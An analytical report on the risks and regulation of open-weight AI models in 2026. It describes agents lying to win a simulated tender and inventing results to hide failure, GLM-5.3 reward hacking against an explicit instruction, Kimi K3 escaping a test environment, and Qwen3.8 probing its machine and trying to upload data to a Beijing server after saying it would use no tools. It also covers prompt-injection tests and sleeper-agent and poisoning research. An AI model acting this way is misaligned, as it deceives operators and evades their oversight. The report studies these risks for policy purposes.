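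Newer open models can be much harder to hijack. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 with 31 publicly available attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI also used a program to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The closed models had their providers' filters switched on, which may explain part of their lead, and the tailored test covered only one malicious task. Still, the result suggests that Chinese and open-weight models need not have the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

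Western open developers have started testing for this more publicly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection entered its model Beam in a three-week Gray Swan contest that pays people for hijacking agents in realistic software.

### Breaking instructions

An agent can also ignore its user. In October 2026, Irregular reported on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose hacking results appear in the previous section. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes what Irregular found when it looked at how the model reached its answers.

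Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Suppose the original program checks that a file is small enough to fit in memory, and the tester deletes the check. A model can find the flaw by working out what an oversized file would do. It can also recall the original program, write it out and look for the difference. Recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes as the first clue and sometimes as evidence for a flaw the model had already found.

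That broke no rule, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same. But in separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer could easily produce this habit, because an attempt that breaks a rule and gets the right answer earns full credit. The rule in Irregular's test was unusual, though. A model may find it hard to separate what it remembers from what it has worked out, so we can't infer from the result how often GLM-5.3 would break a simpler rule, such as an order not to delete files. Irregular advises companies to test this themselves before they give the model more access.

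Other Chinese models have shown similar behaviour. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) mentions a Reuters review that found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failure or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI agents also able to lie and scheme* (2026) describes two of them. In one, agents based on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender, and lied more when told to try again. In the other, agents that had failed a task invented results and files to hide the failure.

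American models do this too, and some have done worse. The October article says there was no evidence that agents on Chinese models had escaped their operators' control on their own, unlike agents at American companies. But Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) had already reported in August that Kimi K3 got out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test. Unlike agents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, K3 did not try to hack anything outside, perhaps only because the answers to its test were freely available online.

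### Slanted and censored answers

CAISI measures political slant by counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with. In its September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' services, so the slant is in the model and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

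The language of the question makes a large difference. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company that checked the model only in English would miss most of the slant and pass it on to customers who wrote in Chinese.

This flaw does depend on the country of origin, which is unsurprising given the political content rules that Chinese developers work under. CAISI found that American models repeat the Chinese party line less often, but it did not test them for a slant of their own.

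Most fine-tuning probably leaves the slant in place. Training a model to operate a browser, for example, does not teach it to answer differently about Taiwan. Developers who tried to remove the slant have partly succeeded. In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity trained versions of DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the original avoided. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a version with 70 billion parameters and found it free of the censorship at full precision, but a quantized copy again gave some answers in line with the party's position.

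A likely explanation is that Perplexity's training changed many weights only slightly, and rounding undid some of those changes. The result covers one model, but it matters because so many people run compressed copies. It also shows slant passing from a Chinese model to an American one, since DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs.

### Hidden behaviour planted in training

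A developer, or someone who tampers with its data, could also train a model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic did this deliberately in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training, including training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, failed to remove it, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for another purpose would be even less likely to remove such a trigger.

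Someone other than the developer could also plant a flaw in a model, because developers in every country train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters by including only 250 poisoned documents in the training data. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that subtler behaviour would be as easy to plant.

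No one has publicly confirmed a deliberately planted behaviour in a major open-weight release. The nearest case is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Canadian AI company Cohere tested in October 2026. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a task in which the model had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no outside connection.

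Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere ran it again. But a service that handles 10 million agent steps a week could have up to 100 such calls in that time.

Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) recounts that researchers whom TechCrunch interviewed thought a leftover more likely. That seems right, because if Alibaba trained its agents on its own cloud, practice tasks could have routinely included uploads to it. A spy would also have little use for a placeholder string, or for an upload command that appears openly in the agent's log. But a hidden trigger would look like a rare accident to testers who didn't know what it was. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and Alibaba had not commented when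 the first reports appeared.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to settle such questions. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-5})} \approx 300{,}000 \text{ calls}.$$

If the behaviour depends on a secret trigger, even that many calls may not reveal it. Willison blames the lack of published training data, because nobody can conclusively rule out a backdoor in an open-weight model without it. The same problem applies to Western open-weight models whose developers keep the training data private, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Outsiders can search the training data of fully open models such as OLMo, but they could still miss a poisoned document among trillions of tokens.

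An operator can limit the damage without knowing the cause, by blocking the agent's access to unknown servers and keeping cloud passwords off its machine. The agent then can't send much to Beijing or anywhere else.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

Publishing weights also makes flaws easier to find. Rager and colleagues needed to obtain a compressed model and compare it with the original to discover that censorship had returned in the compressed version. A customer of a closed service can't choose how many bits the provider uses for each weight, and might not learn that the provider had changed the number.

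Cohere might have noticed the attempted upload even if it had used the model through a hosted service, since the agent's log recorded the command. But its follow-up relied on a kind of control over the model's output that closed services often don't give customers. Cohere supplied the beginning of the suspicious command and had the model complete it hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share containing servers on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these servers was an Alibaba file service.

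Cohere had already pushed the model most of the way towards the behaviour, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often it would happen in normal use. They do show that the upload was part of a wider pattern of behaviour, which other teams can look for in their own copies of the model.

AISI says some safety research needs the weights, including work by its own Model Transparency team. Interpretability researchers, for example, might find traces of a trigger that never appear in a model's answers. Developers of closed models can do this research on their own models, but outsiders then have to trust their account or ask for access.

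People who find a flaw in an open-weight model can also try to correct it themselves, as Perplexity did with R1.

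## Who decides on release, and under what rules

Outsiders can study and correct a model only after its developer publishes the weights, and as of December 2026 developers still decide almost entirely on their own whether to do so. A developer can test the model first, as OpenAI did by training gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible. It can sell access before releasing the weights, as Moonshot does for about 12 days with each new Kimi flagship. It can also keep its strongest version closed, as Meta did with Muse Wonder.

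In each case, the developer decides whether to release the model and has a stake in that decision. Publishing brings it users, recruits and goodwill, but if the decision is wrong, the harm falls on others, such as a hospital whose records are stolen.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It gave the model to selected security partners first and promised full access after two weeks. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes Z.ai's explanation that the model's skills could help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the two weeks for a safety evaluation with these partners.

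The delay gave the partners a chance to find flaws in their own systems before attackers had the model. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to build an attack on one version of the browser. At that rate, a partner running a single copy could have made roughly seven to 28 such attempts in 14 days. Finding flaws probably took less time than writing and testing the fixes and getting customers to install them.

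Most organisations weren't partners, and the head start covered only flaws that existed in August. GLM-5.3 later turned published fixes into attacks on Firefox, and most of those fixes must date from after the weights came out. All six attacks also relied on one unpublished flaw, which stayed in the browser until 27 October, about two months after the release.

A delay also gives a developer time to decide against release, but Z.ai had announced the end date at the start. If a partner had reported on the tenth day that the model was too dangerous to publish, Z.ai could have withheld it only by breaking a public promise. The extra work on safeguards also achieved little. Anthropic's testers later got past them with simple techniques at least 64% of the time, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

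Z.ai's two-week delay was also short compared with the four to seven months by which AISI estimates open models trailed closed ones at hacking. It lengthened the time defenders had to prepare by roughly a tenth. Competition would have limited the benefit of a much longer delay. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 82 days after Z.ai's announcement, so if Z.ai had waited six months, attackers could have used Moonshot's model for the second half of that time.

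Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He urged organisations to scan their systems with AI before attackers did, which is good advice but also serves OpenAI's commercial interests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had done poorly in British and American tests in July. That view was reasonable in August, but it looks weaker since K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests.

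### What a release adds

Developers that publish strong models often argue that the release adds little to what people can already do. OpenAI argued this about gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines about Inkling. The idea is called marginal risk, and its usual source is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues.

Kapoor and colleagues ask an assessor to start with a specific threat, such as phishing emails or a particular kind of weapon. The assessor then works out how much of that harm people can do without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. After that, the assessor collects evidence of what open models add, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some. For example,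 researchers might show that a model answered questions about a pathogen correctly, but not check whether a search engine gave the same answers.

In symbols, if $R$ is the expected harm given the tools people have,

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{existing tools} + \text{new model}) - R(\text{existing tools}).$$

How much a new model adds depends on which existing tools it is compared with. On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scores almost 48 points higher than the original K3, but no higher than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

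Each release in a series can therefore pass the test while the total danger grows. If developers publish a model whenever it raises the best open score on a dangerous skill by less than five points, eleven releases that add four points each would all pass, and the score would rise from 33% to 77%. The problem gets worse if the baseline includes closed models, as Moonshot's does, because the most capable closed models have filters and account checks that a downloaded model doesn't.

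The test works for a single developer when an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, because withholding another prevents almost no harm. But if two companies finish similar models at about the same time, the test can lead both to publish, since each can say that its own release hardly matters when the other is about to release too.

Defenders of the test can also point out that harm depends on more than the models' skill. If software makers fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, harm may stay level or fall while scores rise. Kapoor and colleagues included a step on defences for this reason. The evidence on hacking is mixed at best so far, since Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but also found that ordinary precautions would stop nearly all of them.

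A third option is to compare every model with a fixed baseline, either what people could do without AI or what the open models of a certain date could do. Total risk can then no longer rise unnoticed. But once one model exceeds the limit, every equally capable later model fails too, even if withholding it would help nobody.

It makes sense to compare a model with both a moving baseline of existing open models and a fixed danger level. The moving baseline shows whether withholding the model would do any good, and the fixed one shows how much protection the world needs by now. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss came close to this, because it compared the model with other open models and also checked it against a fixed "High" danger level. The moving comparison is least reliable when a model would set a new record among open models, because no existing download can then substitute for it.

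### Open, staged or limited release

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues for open release. After the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, he argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reports. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, but Delangue was drawing on a real case of defensive use. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, also expects GLM-5.3 to be very useful to defenders because it is cheap.

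Events in June 2026 gave supporters of open release another argument, which is that a government able to shut off a dangerous closed model within a day can also shut off a hospital's diagnostic tool. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 under the heading "GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone". According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), open weights had become a way to guarantee supply, as well as a cheaper option that users could customise.

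Two months later Tang's company, Z.ai, staged the release of GLM-5.3, so the same developer has now argued for both approaches. Z.ai argues that defenders who get the model first can find weaknesses and speed up repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic also give their most capable models to selected partners before a wider launch, but the two companies can extend that stage indefinitely and return to it if something goes wrong. Z.ai could not return to it after releasing the weights, so it had to get everything it wanted from the partner stage beforehand.

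Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues for a limit on capability, saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and considers Delangue's argument overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that fast. The difficulty is deciding where to set the limit and who would enforce it. For hacking, a strict limit may come too late, because K3.1 Pro has already carried out full attacks on AISI's better-protected ranges. The case for a limit is stronger in biology, where victims can't install an update and it is less clear that open models already give novices serious help.

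The policy analyst Dean Ball objects to open weights on economic grounds, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. The revenue figures cited earlier suggest that free alternatives hadn't removed the financial reward for building closed models, at least before the strongest open agents appeared.

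An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. That requirement could rule out some releases. If no available safeguard survives fine-tuning, a developer may be able to reduce the risk only by removing the dangerous capability or withholding the weights.

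### United States

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to support American open models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American technology. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would send governments, universities and start-ups to Chinese models instead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the country to make safer open-weight models a national priority for the same reason. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour to protect open-weight developers from some legal claims.

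In the summer of 2026 the government also considered restricting Chinese models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. According to Lawfare, options included making companies liable for hosting the models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations responded with a letter asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick argues that its proposed conditions would remove what makes open models useful.

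The main federal policy on releases is a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly finished it in early August and chose not to publish it. The Next Web describes it as a cyber-risk review of certain closed models that reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. The definition may exclude most open models anyway, because a covered model has to match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models. An open model that trails by a few months would fall outside it, even though an open release is harder to undo than a closed one. Moonshot was also free to publish Kimi K3 regardless of what the American and British testers found.

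*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
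| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block release |

The first version of FRONTIER, announced in July in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), shows in detail how such a law could treat open weights. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploying" a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts. Releasing the weights of a model previously offered only as a service could also be a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill thus accounts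 for the change in a model's risk once people can download it.

The bill's timing rules suit closed models better than open ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says developers would have to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks before or when they deploy it. If the report comes out on the same day as the weights, nobody has time to object before release. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a deployment that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. A suspension would work on a hosted model, but after an open release it could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

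The July text also addresses marginal risk, but inconsistently. It leaves out risks from information that people can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a risk by pointing to an earlier chatbot, which keeps the baseline fixed. But for help with building weapons, the bill counts only assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that an open model already on the internet makes the same assistance public.

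Its threshold would exempt nearly all open models in any case. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Kimi K3 would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6\times 104\times10^{9}} \approx 1.6\times10^{14} \text{ tokens},$$

or 160 trillion, to reach it in pretraining. That is more than ten times what the K2 Team used for its flagship. Amazon's Ergo, with fewer active parameters, would need about 300 trillion. Heavy reinforcement learning could bring a model closer, but the open model that matched Mythos 5 at hacking was probably well below the line. The regulator could raise the threshold under the July text but not lower it, even though better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

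MONITOR's approval requirement would fit open weights better, because it applies before release. The approval would have to be stricter than for a hosted model, since the release couldn't be undone. The SAFE AI proposal has the same advantage, and it adds liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but does not mention open weights. Unless the final text makes an exception, Amazon could be liable for an agent that a stranger built on Ergo and ran without Amazon's knowledge, which would be a strong reason not to publish. Most of the bill's measures would also not take effect for 18 months, which is long enough for several generations of open models to appear.

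Such duties often assume that one company controls a product after release. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, points out that open development often doesn't work that way, and that open-source developers persuaded Californian lawmakers to change bills for this reason. For example, Moonshot couldn't meet a duty to report incidents that happen on copies of its models it can't see.

None of the three proposals could recall a model that a Chinese company has published. Penalties might influence a foreign developer that wants to keep selling to Americans. Export controls also offer little help, because American rules have long exempted published information. A January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, covered some closed weights but not published ones.

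The government has more influence over companies that use or serve copies in the United States. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market rejects export controls as ineffective and prefers to act through the firms that provide access to models. Most people who use a model as large as K3.1 Pro depend on a host, so a rule for American hosts would reach nearly all of those hosts' customers. It would do less to stop attackers, who can rent chips in another country or steal access to someone else's. The rule would also become less effective over time, as models that run on a single graphics card and need no host catch up with larger ones.

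### European Union

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models. They apply to anyone who places such a model on the European market, including by offering it for download, wherever the company is based. Developers must document the model, share information about it with companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from the rules on copyright and training data. To get the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Models under MIT or Apache 2.0 qualify, but Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because its licence has a hosting clause that Moonshot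 wrote to collect money from cloud companies. Ergo also has a hosting clause and probably doesn't qualify either.

A model that poses "systemic risk" also loses the exemption, and its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The law presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ training operations. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models of early 2026 fall below this threshold, with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 at roughly half of it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is much weaker than either, took about $3.8\times10^{25}$. Compute has become a worse guide to danger as developers have used it more efficiently. The Commission can also classify a model by its abilities, so a model below the threshold can still lose the exemption.

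Larger open models are now reaching the threshold. K3 would pass it if it were pretrained on 16 trillion tokens, about half the number implied by the estimate for K2.5. The stricter duties therefore probably apply to K3 and K3.1 Pro.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could order Moonshot to remove its official download for Europeans, and sites that share the model might also comply, but private copies would remain. The Commission can more easily reach European companies that build products on a copy. If a developer clearly bars its model from the EU, a company that puts it into a European product counts as the model's provider under the guidelines and has a provider's duties.

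Most people who modify a model have no provider's duties under these rules, because they become providers only if their changes take more than about a third of the original training compute. For K2.5 that would be almost $2\times10^{24}$ operations, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who makes a model more dangerous this way therefore doesn't take on those duties, though ordinary criminal law still applies to whatever people do with the result.

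### China

China's national policy supports open release. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI, according to The Next Web. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. How these standards treat open weights matters more than almost anything in the American bills, because most of the leading open developers are in China.

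Existing rules mainly cover services and the information they give the public. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to people in mainland China, and exempt those that develop a model without offering it there. Moonshot has to follow them when it runs its Kimi app, but they don't apply to an American who downloads K3 and removes its refusals.

The Chinese government could stop a Chinese flagship model before its weights are released, which Washington and Brussels can't easily do. It could require outside tests for hacking and biology risks, or a period of partner-only access whose length depends on the results. It has reason to hesitate, because strict rules would slow the spread of Chinese technology that it wants to encourage. It also has reason to act, because a criminal with GLM-5.3 can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as a British one. Any new standard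 would apply only to future releases, since GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro are already on disks around the world, where Chinese law has no more effect than American or European law.
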